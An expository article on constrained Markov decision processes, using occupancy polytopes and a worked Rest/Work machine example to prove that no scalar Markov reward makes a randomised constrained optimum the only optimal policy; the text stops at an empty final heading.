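# Why No Scalar Markov Reward Makes a Randomised Constrained Optimum the Only Optimal Policy

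## Constrained decision problems and the need to randomise

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It is a standard tool in operations research, control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work well. At every step, the decision-maker (the "agent") observes the state of the world and picks an action. The world then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Writing down an MDP requires a list of states, a list of actions, the transition probabilities, a start distribution (the chance of beginning in each state) and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. Both lists are finite here.

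A *scalar Markov reward* puts one number on every pair of a state and an action, and the numbers stay the same over time. The agent's return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that with γ = 1/2 a reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now. The agent wants the expected return to be as large as possible. Multiplying the sum by (1 − γ) turns it into a weighted average, in which an agent that earns 1 at every step has value 1 whatever the discount factor. All values below carry this factor.

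A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2011) defines a deterministic policy as one that always prescribes the same action in a given state, and a randomised policy as one that draws the action from a probability distribution. Here, a policy counts as randomised only if it gives positive probability to two or more actions in at least one state that it reaches, because randomising in a state the agent never reaches has no effect.

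An unconstrained discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and the same policy is optimal for every start distribution. Dolgov and Durfee count this among the most important results of the theory. Suppose the agent knows the best value it can attain from each state. In any state, it can then calculate, for each action, the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and take an action with the highest total. If two actions tie, the agent can take either or randomise between them, but randomising doesn't improve the value.

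Reinforcement learning relies heavily on the idea that a single reward is enough. Richard Sutton gave this idea its best-known form in 2004, now called the *reward hypothesis*. As worded in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), it holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) explains that the hypothesis can be read as advice to work on single-objective problems, because progress is fastest there, or as a claim that one reward function suffices for whatever problem we want an agent to solve. Problems with a budget contradict the second reading.

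### A limit on expected cost

A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with two numbers on each state-action pair, a reward and a cost, together with a budget b. The task is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b,

where V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected discounted reward and the expected discounted cost of the policy π. A policy that solves this problem is a constrained optimum. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for everything that follows. (Some authors ask for a second reward to stay above a threshold. That is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

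*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) lists typical reasons for using such a model: to keep energy use within a budget, risk below a safety threshold, and breaches of service targets within limits. Dolgov and Durfee mention telecommunications, where an operator wants high throughput but must meet conditions on average delay.

The limit applies to the average cost over all possible runs from the start, so a single run may cost far more than b if others cost less. Gan and Mandal consider this too weak for some safety-critical uses, and they study a stricter model that bounds the expected future cost after every history the agent may reach. In their model, the agent may need to remember its past to act optimally. In the standard model, which is used here, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

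### The Rest/Work machine

In a small example, a machine has two states, Rest and Work, and begins in Rest. In Rest it can *wait* (stay in Rest) or *start* (go to Work). In Work it can *pause* (go back to Rest) or *continue* (stay in Work). Each step in Work earns a reward of 1, whichever action the machine takes, and each *continue* incurs a cost of 1. The discount factor is 1/2.

There are four deterministic policies but only three distinct behaviours, because a machine that waits in Rest never reaches Work, so the action the policy assigns to Work has no effect.

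| Behaviour | Steps spent in Work | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | none | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate (start, pause, start, …) | 1, 3, 5, … | 1/3 | 0 |
| Continue forever | 1, 2, 3, … | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The alternating machine earns ½ × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …) = ½ × 2/3 = 1/3. If the budget is 1/4, continuing forever exceeds it, so the best deterministic policy is to alternate, which earns 1/3 and uses none of the budget.

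A randomised policy can spend it. Let the machine always start when in Rest, and when in Work let it continue with probability 0.6 and pause with probability 0.4. To find what this earns, write w, s, p and c for the discounted frequencies of wait, start, pause and continue, normalised so that they add up to 1. (These four numbers are the policy's *occupancy measure*.) They have to satisfy one balance equation per state, the *flow equations*:

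Rest: w + s = 1/2 + (w + p)/2

Work: p + c = (s + c)/2

The left side of each equation is the frequency of being in the state. The right side is the share that comes from starting there, which is 1 − γ = 1/2 for Rest and 0 for Work, plus γ times the frequency of the actions that lead into the state. A policy's reward is u = p + c, the frequency of Work, and its cost is c.

For the policy just described, w = 0, s = 1 − u and c = 0.6u. The Work equation becomes u = (1 − u + 0.6u)/2, so 2.4u = 1 and u = 5/12. The cost is 0.6 × 5/12 = 1/4, which is exactly the budget. The remaining frequencies are s = 7/12 and p = 1/6, and the Rest equation also holds, since 7/12 = 1/2 + 1/12. Randomising raises the reward from 1/3 to 5/12, a 25% increase.

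No other policy within the budget does as well. Putting s = 1 − w − u into the Work equation gives, for every policy,

u = (1 + c − w)/3.

Because c ≤ 1/4 and w ≥ 0, the reward is at most 5/12, and it reaches this maximum only if w = 0 and c = 1/4. The only policy with these values always starts and continues with probability c/u = 0.6.

A machine with memory could get the same result without randomising. It would continue the first time it is in Work and pause every time after that. It would then work at steps 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, incur a cost of 1/4 for its single "continue", and earn a reward of 5/12. This rule is not a deterministic policy in the sense used here, since it takes different actions in the same state at different times. Szepesvári proves that for every policy, with or without memory, there is a memoryless one with exactly the same frequencies and therefore the same reward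 and cost. We therefore lose nothing by considering only memoryless policies, although the memoryless equivalent may have to randomise. From here on, "policy" means a memoryless policy.

### How much randomness, and where

The optimal probability depends on where the process starts, which never happens in an unconstrained MDP. If the Rest/Work machine started in Work, with the budget still at 1/4, the same calculation would give a continuation probability of 1/3 instead of 0.6.

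In Szepesvári's published example, the optimal policy depends on the probability of starting in each state. There are two states, L and R. In L the agent can stay or move to R, and once in R it stays there. Every step in R gives 1 under both the main reward and a second reward, and staying in L gives 0 under both. Moving from L to R gives 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. The agent must maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at 0 or above. For simplicity, Szepesvári sets the discount factor to 0, so only the first step counts. Let β be the probability of starting in L. If the agent stays in L with probability x, its expected second reward is (1 − β) − β(1 − x), which is at least 0 only if x ≥ (2β − 1)/β. The expected main reward falls as x rises, so for β above 1/2 the optimal x is exactly (2β − 1)/β. The agent should therefore stay in L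 with probability 1/3 if β is 0.6, and 2/3 if β is 0.75.

For any β strictly between 1/2 and 1, the only deterministic policy that meets the constraint is to stay in L, which earns 1 − β, half of the 2(1 − β) that the randomised optimum earns. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rework the example in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* and point out that the randomised optimum is unique. They also check that this holds when future rewards count. With a discount factor of 1/4 and a 7/9 chance of starting in L, the only optimal policy in L is to choose by tossing a fair coin.

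Not much randomness is necessary, though. Szepesvári cites a result from Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained MDPs that with n constraints there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. The Rest/Work machine has one budget, and its optimal policy randomises in one state. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) draws on the same book for a similar bound in medical trial design.

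The need to randomise also arises only in some models, of which finite ones are the main example. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) studies problems with a continuum of states. It shows that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the start distribution and the transitions are *atomless*, meaning that no single state ever has positive probability. Roughly, the state then varies so finely that a policy can use its exact value in place of a coin flip.

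One might still prefer to forbid randomising because, as Szepesvári concedes, it is often "too hard to sell". If what a customer sees on a website is chosen at random, somebody will ask who is accountable for the outcome. But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, as in the L/R example, and it can also be hard to find. Linear programming solves the constrained problem over all policies in polynomial time, whereas even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none.

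### Whether one reward can do the work of a budget

Bowling and colleagues trace the conflict between budgets and the reward hypothesis to independence, a standard axiom of rational preference. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. In their example, an agent takes two actions in a row, each L or R. The main reward totals 1 after LL or RL and 0 after LR or RR. A second reward totals 1 after RR and −1 after anything else, and its expectation must not be negative. An even chance of RL or RR is acceptable, while LL for certain is not, so the gamble ranks above LL. If each option is replaced by a half chance of that option and a half chance of RR, both mixtures are acceptable. The mixture made from LL has an expected main reward of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for the other, so the order reverses and independence is violated.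 Any ranking by expected return obeys independence, so no reward reproduces the full ranking that a budget implies.

A reward that ranks many policies wrongly might still rank the right one first, which is all an agent that maximises it needs. In the Rest/Work machine, a reward of 1 for each step in Work makes continuing forever the best policy. If the reward also subtracts 1 for each "continue", alternating becomes best. The question is whether a penalty between 0 and 1, or some other reward, would make continuing with probability 0.6 the best policy.

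Such rewards exist, but none of them makes that policy the *only* optimal one. In any finite MDP, a scalar Markov reward that makes a randomised policy optimal also makes some deterministic policy optimal. If the randomised policy is a constrained optimum and no deterministic policy within the budget does equally well, then under any such reward at least one of the deterministic policies tied with it exceeds the budget. For the Rest/Work machine, the policy that exceeds the budget is to continue forever, at twice the permitted cost.

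## Policies as points of a polytope

The frequencies w, s, p and c determined both the reward and the cost of a policy for the Rest/Work machine. Every policy in a finite MDP has such a list of frequencies. Together these lists form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and its corners are the lists of the deterministic policies.

### The occupancy measure and the flow equations

Let μ(j) be the probability of starting in state j. The occupancy measure of a policy assigns to each state i and action a the number

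x(i, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in i and takes a at step t),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. Because of the factor 1 − γ, one can read these numbers as probabilities: if the process stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ, then x(i, a) would be the chance that the agent's last move was to take a in i. Write x(i) for the sum of x(i, a) over all actions, which is the frequency of the state itself.

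The machine's two flow equations are a case of a general one, which holds for every state j:

x(j) = (1 − γ)μ(j) + γ Σ x(i, a) P(j | i, a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and P(j | i, a) is the probability of moving to j after taking a in i. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* derives the equation by separating the first step from the rest. Being in j at step 0 contributes (1 − γ)μ(j). Being in j at any later step t + 1 means arriving from some pair that the agent used at step t, and the discount weight of step t + 1 is γ times that of step t. Adding up all these arrivals gives the second term. Summing the equations over all states shows that the total frequency T satisfies T = (1 − γ) + γT, so T = 1 follows without a separate condition.

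The converse is less obvious: every non-negative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. To find the policy, divide:

π(a | i) = x(i, a) / x(i) wherever x(i) > 0,

and choose anything in the remaining states. The machine's continuation probability of 0.6 came from the same division, c/u.

To check the rule, we can substitute x(i)π(a | i) for x(i, a) in the flow equations. This gives one equation per state, involving only the state frequencies, and the true state frequencies of π satisfy the same equations. The solution is unique because the difference δ between any two solutions satisfies δ(j) = γ Σᵢ δ(i)P_π(j | i), where P_π(j | i) is the probability of moving from i to j under π. Taking absolute values and summing over j gives Σⱼ |δ(j)| ≤ γ Σᵢ |δ(i)|, since the transition probabilities from i sum to 1. Because γ is below 1, δ must be zero. So x(i) is the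 frequency with which π is in i, and x is the occupancy measure of π.

### Linear in frequencies, not in probabilities

The expected return of a policy is the sum of x(i, a)r(i, a) over all pairs (i, a). It is therefore linear in the occupancy measure x, so averaging two occupancy measures with any weights averages their returns with the same weights. The cost is also linear in x, so the constrained problem is a linear program. It maximises a linear function of the frequencies x(i, a) under linear constraints, which are the flow equations, x ≥ 0 and the budget.

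The return is not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose the Rest/Work machine always starts and then continues with probability q. Its reward is 1/(3 − q) and its cost is q/(3 − q). The reward is 1/3 at q = 0 and 1/2 at q = 1, but at q = 1/2 it is 2/5, which is less than the halfway value of 5/12. The cost at q = 1/2 is 1/5, so a machine that tosses a fair coin in Work uses only part of a budget of 1/4. The return is nonlinear because q changes both what the machine does in Work and how often it is there.

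### Corners, edges and faces

A *polytope* is a bounded set defined by a finite list of linear equations and inequalities, in any number of dimensions. Convex polygons, cubes and pyramids are examples. The occupancy measures of a finite MDP form a polytope, called the *occupancy polytope*, whose points have one coordinate for each state-action pair.

A polytope contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Each point on the segment between two policies corresponds to tossing a biased coin once, before the first step, and then following the selected policy for ever. The coin's bias determines the position on the segment. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) note in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* that such mixtures are easy to carry out because all the randomness comes at the start.

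The points of the polytope at which a linear function of the coordinates is largest form a *face*. For a cube on a table, the height above the table is largest on the entire top side. A linear function that also increases slightly towards one corner of the top is largest only at that corner. A face that is a single point is a *vertex*, and a face that is a segment is an *edge*. The whole polytope is also a face, because a constant function takes its largest value everywhere. Expected return is a linear function of the coordinates, so the optimal points for any reward form a face.

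Equivalently, a vertex is a point of the polytope that does not lie strictly between two of its other points. This description is easier to use in proofs.

### The vertices are the deterministic policies

The occupancy measure x of a deterministic policy f is a vertex, because it does not lie between two other occupancy measures. Suppose x is a weighted average of two occupancy measures y and z, with both weights positive. Frequencies are never negative, so y and z are zero wherever x is zero. In every state with positive frequency under y, only the action that f prescribes can therefore have positive frequency. Dividing y's state-action frequencies by the state's total frequency then gives f in each of these states, so y is the occupancy measure of f, which is x. The same argument shows that z equals x.

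For the other direction, suppose a policy π reaches a state i and takes action a there with probability q, strictly between 0 and 1. Let π₁ always take a in i. Let π₀ never take a in i but keep the other actions in their old proportions. Everywhere else, both do what π does. Both reach i, because an agent's choices in i cannot affect whether it gets there in the first place. Let d₁ and d₀ be the frequencies of i under π₁ and π₀, and average their occupancy measures with weights θ and 1 − θ. Outside i, dividing the averaged frequencies gives the action probabilities of π. In i, it gives action a with probability

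θd₁ / (θd₁ + (1 − θ)d₀).

This rises continuously from 0 to 1 as θ does, so it equals q for some θ strictly between 0 and 1, and the average is then the occupancy measure of π. The two endpoints differ because π₁ takes a in i and π₀ doesn't. The occupancy measure of π therefore lies strictly between two other points, so the occupancy measure of a policy that randomises in a state it reaches is never a vertex.

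Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum use "split" for this kind of decomposition in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. Splitting can continue until only deterministic policies remain, because each piece uses fewer actions than the policy it came from. Every occupancy measure is therefore a weighted average of vertices. Guo and Song (2011) prove the vertex theorem for continuous-time processes in *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, and note that their argument also works in discrete time.

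Choices in states that the agent never reaches leave the occupancy measure unchanged, so several policies can share a vertex. The machine's four deterministic policies therefore have only three vertices between them. How many vertices there are depends on the start distribution. If the machine starts in Rest or Work with equal probability, every policy reaches both states, and the four deterministic policies have four different occupancy measures:

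- wait and pause: (3/4, 0, 1/4, 0)
- wait and continue: (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2)
- start and pause: (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0)
- start and continue: (0, 1/4, 0, 3/4)

The polytope is then a quadrilateral instead of a triangle.

Larger problems can have far too many vertices to list. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, gives a two-step example in which the first action leads at random to one of m states, with probabilities proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each state has two actions, one scoring 1 and the other 0. The 2ᵐ deterministic policies then all have different expected scores. A linear program avoids listing the vertices because it works with the flow equations, and there is only one of these per state.

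### The triangle of the Rest/Work machine

With the original start in Rest, the four frequencies (wait, start, pause, continue) satisfy two flow equations, so their possible values form a two-dimensional figure. It is a triangle with vertices (1, 0, 0, 0) for waiting forever, (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0) for alternating, and (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) for continuing forever. The frequency of *continue* is zero on the side between waiting forever and alternating, that of *pause* is zero between waiting forever and continuing forever, and that of *wait* is zero between alternating and continuing forever.

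The constrained optimum (0, 7/12, 1/6, 1/4) is the midpoint of the side between the alternating policy and the policy that continues forever. It weights the two policies equally, but the machine continues with probability 0.6 because the policies spend different amounts of discounted time in Work. The policy that continues forever spends half of its discounted time there, and the alternating policy spends a third. Continuing forever therefore accounts for (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5 of the mixture's discounted time in Work, which agrees with the formula for θ above.

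For any budget b between 0 and 1/2, the optimum puts weight 2b on continuing forever, while its continuation probability is 3b/(1 + b). With a budget of 1/10, the weight is 0.2 and the probability is about 0.27.

The machine can thus carry out the optimum either by tossing a biased coin each time it is in Work, or by tossing a fair coin once at the start and then, depending on the result, alternating or continuing forever. Both methods have the same expected reward and cost, but individual runs differ. With a single toss at the start, the cost of a run is either 0 or 1/2, twice the budget.

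### The smallest face around a policy

For a randomised policy, the face that matters is the smallest one containing its occupancy measure. This face consists of all occupancy measures that use only state-action pairs the policy uses.

To prove this, let x be the policy's occupancy measure, and consider the negative of the total frequency of all pairs where x is zero. This linear function is never above 0 on the polytope, and it equals 0 exactly at the points just described, so they form a face. To show that no smaller face contains x, let y be any of these points other than x. Because y is zero wherever x is, we can move a little way from x directly away from y without making any frequency negative. So x lies strictly between y and another point z of the polytope. If a linear function is largest at x, it can't be lower at y, because it would then be higher at z. Any face that contains x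 therefore also contains y.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove a more general version for absorbing MDPs, in which every run ends in a terminal set of states after a finite expected time and the agent maximises undiscounted total reward. Discounting is a special case in which the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. Because their state spaces may be infinite, they need a stronger condition: an occupancy measure ν belongs to the smallest face around μ if, for some constant c, ν is at most c times μ everywhere. With finitely many state-action pairs, this is the same as ν using only pairs that μ uses.

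The size of the face is easy to calculate. Moving within it means changing the frequencies of the pairs in use, subject to one flow equation for each state the policy reaches. These equations are independent, since once the frequencies of all but one action in each of those states are set, the rest follow by the uniqueness argument above. The dimension of the smallest face is therefore

(number of pairs in use) − (number of states reached),

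or the number of *extra actions*, counting each action beyond the first in every state the policy reaches.

| Point (wait, start, pause, continue) | Policy | Extra actions | Smallest face |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | Alternate | 0 | Vertex |
| (0, 7/12, 1/6, 1/4) | Start; continue with probability 3/5 | 1 | Edge |
| (1/3, 7/18, 1/9, 1/6) | Start with probability 7/13; continue with probability 3/5 | 2 | Whole triangle |

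Two deterministic policies that differ only in one state that they reach are always joined by an edge. A mixture of two vertices can lie in the interior of a larger face. With the equal-chance start, the midpoint between "wait and pause" and "start and continue" is (3/8, 1/8, 1/8, 3/8). All four state-action pairs have positive weight, so the smallest face containing this point is the whole quadrilateral.

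### How many states need randomising

A budget cuts the polytope, and the best remaining point may lie on an edge or further inside. Under m constraints, some optimum lies on an at most m-dimensional face of the original polytope. That optimum uses at most m actions beyond one per state, which gives the textbook bound of at most m randomised states.

A constrained optimum with k extra actions can be moved in k independent directions within the smallest face containing it. Requiring the m costs to stay constant removes at most m of these directions, so if k is greater than m, at least one remains. The reward must also be constant along that direction, because otherwise moving one way or the other would increase it, and the starting point would not be optimal. Moving along that direction until some frequency reaches zero therefore gives an equally good policy with fewer extra actions. Repeating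 this step leaves at most m extra actions.

The usual proof counts variables in the linear program. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) gives a version for problems with a fixed number of steps. At a vertex of the feasible region, at least as many conditions hold with equality as there are variables. Only the flow equations and the m budgets can hold with equality without setting a frequency to zero, so the number of positive frequencies is at most the number of flow equations plus m. If the policy reaches every state, each state has at least one positive frequency, which leaves at most m others. The same bound holds if the policy misses some states, because their flow equations reduce to 0 = 0 and drop out of the count.

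For the Rest/Work machine with its single budget, the count allows up to three of the four frequencies to be positive. If a second constraint, say for maintenance, requires the frequency of waiting to be at least 1/6, the optimum becomes (1/6, 17/36, 1/9, 1/4). The machine then starts with probability 17/23 and continues with probability 9/13, so it randomises in both states, and no other policy does as well. The bound is therefore tight for two constraints, although an optimum may need less randomness. For example, the machine needs none with one budget of exactly 0 or 1/2. The bound also doesn't cover every optimum, because if all rewards were equal, every policy within the budget would be optimal, however much it randomised.

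These ideas come from operations research. Kallenberg (2013) treats the chapter on state-action frequencies in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book as the starting point for MDPs with additional constraints. In 1985, Beutler and Ross showed that, with a single limit on a long-run average, a biased coin between two deterministic policies is enough for an optimal policy. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), first published in 1999, has a section on the number of randomisations for discounted costs, and Guo and Song take their version of the bound from there.

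They also give a version for mixtures, in which some optimum under N constraints is a mixture of at most N + 1 deterministic policies. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that mixing d + 1 deterministic policies is enough to reproduce any policy's expected totals on d criteria. With reward and one cost, d is 2, so three policies suffice, and a point inside the machine's triangle needs all three. A constrained optimum needs only two because it lies on the boundary of the set of achievable pairs of reward and cost.

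### Where the picture changes

The match between points and policies depends on the discount factor. In an *average-reward* problem, the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step. The flow equations lose their start term, and the uniqueness argument fails because γ is replaced by 1. In the Rest/Work machine, the equations become s = p and w + s + p + c = 1. One solution is (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), which means waiting half the time and continuing half the time. Dividing each frequency by its state's total gives the policy "wait in Rest, continue in Work", but a machine that follows this policy from Rest never leaves Rest, so its frequencies are (1, 0, 0, 0). Memoryless policies that rarely switch can have frequencies arbitrarily close to (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), but none reaches it exactly.

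The problem arises because this policy has two *recurrent classes*, sets of states that the process never leaves once inside. Kallenberg lists further examples for general average-reward problems. A vertex of the standard linear program can have two positive variables in one state, and so belong to a policy that isn't deterministic. Two different solutions can also lead to the same deterministic policy. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) excludes such cases by assuming that every deterministic policy has a single recurrent class. The bound on randomisation holds more widely than the match between vertices and deterministic policies. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) shows, under very general conditions and for countably many states, that m limits on long-run averages require at most m randomisations.

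With discounting, countably many states cause little difficulty. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that, if any policy meets M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. A memoryless policy of this kind may still have to randomise infinitely often in a single run, as in the Rest/Work machine, where it randomises on every visit to Work. The paper therefore also constructs optimal policies that change their rule over time and whose randomisation in any run is limited by the number of constraints.

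Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that for every policy in an atomless problem, which has a continuum of states, there is a deterministic policy with the same expected return on each of any finite number of criteria. Atomless problems therefore have deterministic optimal policies. For example, suppose the Rest/Work machine also has a dial that shows a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and that the reading is part of the state. The deterministic rule "always start, and in Work continue if the dial shows less than 0.6" earns 5/12 at a cost of 1/4, exactly like the randomised optimum. In a finite problem, by contrast, the deterministic policies produce only finitely many pairs of reward and cost, and randomising fills in the region between them.

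Piunovskiy and Zhang show in *Extreme Occupation Measures in Markov Decision Processes with an Absorbing State* that, in these larger spaces, every finite occupancy measure that is an extreme point, the counterpart of a vertex, still comes from a deterministic policy. If the machine with the dial ignores the reading and tosses its own coin, its occupancy measure still lies strictly between two others. The continuum adds a deterministic policy that has the same reward and cost as the coin toss but lies at a different point of the set.

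## Why a randomised policy is never the only optimum of a scalar reward

A designer who wants an agent to follow a particular policy can often specify only the reward. Depending on how strict the designer's requirement is, a reward "expresses" that policy if the policy is optimal, if the optimal policies are exactly a chosen set that includes it, or if it is the only optimal policy.

A reward of 0 for every state-action pair makes every policy optimal, including every constrained optimum, because all policies earn 0. An agent that maximises this reward has no reason to follow one policy rather than another, so it matters which other policies are optimal too.

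### What reward designers have asked for

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any given deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, and call the question in this form "rather trivial". They want the reward to rank all policies in the designer's order, because in complex environments a learning algorithm rarely finds the exact optimum. For a budget, their order puts policies that keep within it above those that don't, ranking the first group by reward and the second by how little they exceed the budget. They prove that no scalar Markov reward produces this order unless the constraint is degenerate, for example because every policy meets it. The constraint in the Rest/Work machine isn't degenerate, since costs range from 0 to 1/2 around a budget of 1/4. This result concerns the whole order, though, so it doesn't rule out a reward that gets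 most of the order wrong but still makes the right policy the only optimum.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study when a reward can realise a chosen set of acceptable deterministic policies, meaning that every policy in the set is optimal and every other deterministic policy earns strictly less. For some sets, no reward does this. In their main example, an agent with two states and two actions should take a different action in each state. Two deterministic policies do so, and any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes optimal the two policies that take the same action in both states.

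The optimal points for a reward form a face of the occupancy polytope. Every face is also the optimal set of some reward, because the coefficients of the linear function that defines the face can serve as the reward. A reward can therefore realise a set of deterministic policies only if their occupancy measures are exactly the vertices of a face. The Rest/Work machine has the same difficulty if it starts in either state with equal probability. If we call *wait* and *continue* "stay", and *start* and *pause* "switch", the policies that take each action in exactly one state are "wait and pause" and "start and continue". These are opposite corners of the quadrilateral, and the midpoint between them lies in its interior. The only face that contains both corners is therefore the whole quadrilateral, so any reward that makes both policies optimal makes every policy optimal.

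Abel and colleagues also try a looser requirement, under which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. If three of the four policies are acceptable and the fourth, which takes the second action everywhere, is not, the designer can meet this requirement by giving the second action a lower reward. No reward meets it when the two acceptable policies are opposite corners. Their midpoint, (3/8, 1/8, 1/8, 3/8), is also three quarters of "wait and continue" plus one quarter of "start and pause", so under any reward the average return of the two acceptable policies is a weighted average of the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both do better than both of the others.

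Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies for each of many settings, by default with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that realised them. The share that a reward could realise fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose, but the geometry also suggests this trend, since policies that differ in many states rarely share a small face.

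*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a general test that also covers randomised policies. The test counts a policy as acceptable if its return reaches a threshold, even if the policy isn't optimal. One reward with one threshold can separate a finite list of good policies from a finite list of bad ones exactly when no weighted average of the good occupancy measures equals a weighted average of the bad ones. The machine's randomised optimum fails this test if the bad list contains both alternating and continuing forever. Its occupancy measure is the midpoint of theirs, so its return is always the average of their returns and can't exceed both.

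Miura proves that several rewards, each with a threshold, can separate good policies from bad ones whenever no bad policy is a weighted average of good ones. In the example of Abel and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.9, two rewards are enough. They require the agent to take the second action for at least 20% and at most 80% of its discounted time. For the Rest/Work machine, three limits (no waiting, at least 1/4 of *continue* and at most 1/4 of *continue*) leave only the randomised optimum. But these limits make the problem constrained again, so the designer still has no single reward to maximise.

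### The theorem

Every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, whatever the reward, so a randomised policy can't be the only optimum. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this argument against replacing a budget with a single reward. The argument guarantees only one deterministic optimal policy and doesn't identify which deterministic policies are optimal. The following theorem is more precise.

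*Suppose a policy randomises in at least one state that it reaches. Then any scalar Markov reward that makes it optimal also makes optimal at least two deterministic policies with different occupancy measures. In the states they reach, these policies use only actions that the randomised policy uses.*

Let x be the occupancy measure of the randomised policy, and let r be a reward that makes the policy optimal. The expected return is r·x, the sum of x(i, a)r(i, a) over all state-action pairs. Since the return is linear in the occupancy measure, the optimal occupancy measures form a face F of the set of all occupancy measures, and x lies in F.

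The next step is to show that x is a weighted average of vertices that also lie in F. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the set of occupancy measures as the *convex hull* of the points of the deterministic policies, meaning all their weighted averages. We can therefore write

x = θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θₘvₘ,

where the v's are different vertices and the weights are positive and add up to 1. By linearity, r·x is the average of the returns r·v₁, …, r·vₘ with the same weights. No policy earns more than r·x. If any of these vertices earned less, the average would be less than r·x, which is impossible. So they all earn exactly r·x and all lie in F.

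By the vertex theorem, each of these vertices belongs to a deterministic policy. The policy for x randomises in a state it reaches, so the same theorem implies that x isn't a vertex, and the average must contain at least two vertices. Frequencies are never negative, so each vertex in the average is zero wherever x is zero. The deterministic policies therefore use only state-action pairs that the randomised policy uses.

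If an optimal randomised policy has k extra actions, at least k + 1 deterministic policies are also optimal. The smallest face containing the randomised policy has dimension k, so it has at least k + 1 vertices, and each vertex is optimal whenever the randomised policy is. For the machine's policy that starts with probability 7/13 and continues with probability 3/5, that face is the whole triangle, so any reward that makes this policy optimal gives every policy the same return.

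Such a reward can differ between actions. Suppose the machine earns 2 for *wait*, 3 for *start*, 0 for *pause* and 1 for *continue*. Waiting forever earns 2. Alternating earns 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2, and continuing forever earns 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2. Every other policy is a mixture of these, so it earns 2 as well.

### A second proof, from Bellman's equation

The same result follows without any geometry from the equation, due to Richard Bellman, that links the best value of a state to the best values of its successors. Let V*(i) be the highest expected discounted return from state i, here without the factor 1 − γ. Define the *gap* of action a in state i as

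g(i, a) = V*(i) − r(i, a) − γ Σⱼ P(j | i, a)V*(j).

The gap is what the agent loses by taking a once in i and acting optimally afterwards. It is never negative, and in every state at least one action has a gap of 0.

Now solve the definition for r(i, a), multiply by x(i, a) and sum over all pairs. On the right-hand side, the value V*(j) of each state j appears with the coefficient

x(j) − γ Σ x(i, a)P(j | i, a),

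which equals (1 − γ)μ(j) by the flow equations. Hence

r·x = (1 − γ) Σⱼ μ(j)V*(j) − Σ x(i, a)g(i, a).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is the policy's total loss. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when every action it uses, in every state it reaches, has a gap of 0.

If an optimal policy randomises between actions a and b in state i, both actions have a gap of 0. A deterministic policy that picks one of the used actions in each state the randomised policy reaches also loses nothing, so it is optimal too. Two such policies can both reach i and act differently there, one taking a and the other b. Before i, both follow a shortest route from a possible start state through the actions in use, which a deterministic policy can do because the route never visits a state twice.

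If the machine's previous reward is changed so that *wait* earns 0, then V*(Rest) = 4 and V*(Work) = 2. In Work, *pause* is worth 0 + 4/2 = 2 and *continue* is worth 1 + 2/2 = 2, so both have a gap of 0. In Rest, *start* is worth 3 + 2/2 = 4 and *wait* is worth 4/2 = 2, so *wait* has a gap of 2. A policy's loss is therefore twice its frequency of *wait*, and every policy that always chooses *start* in Rest is optimal, whatever it does in Work.

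### The best a reward can do

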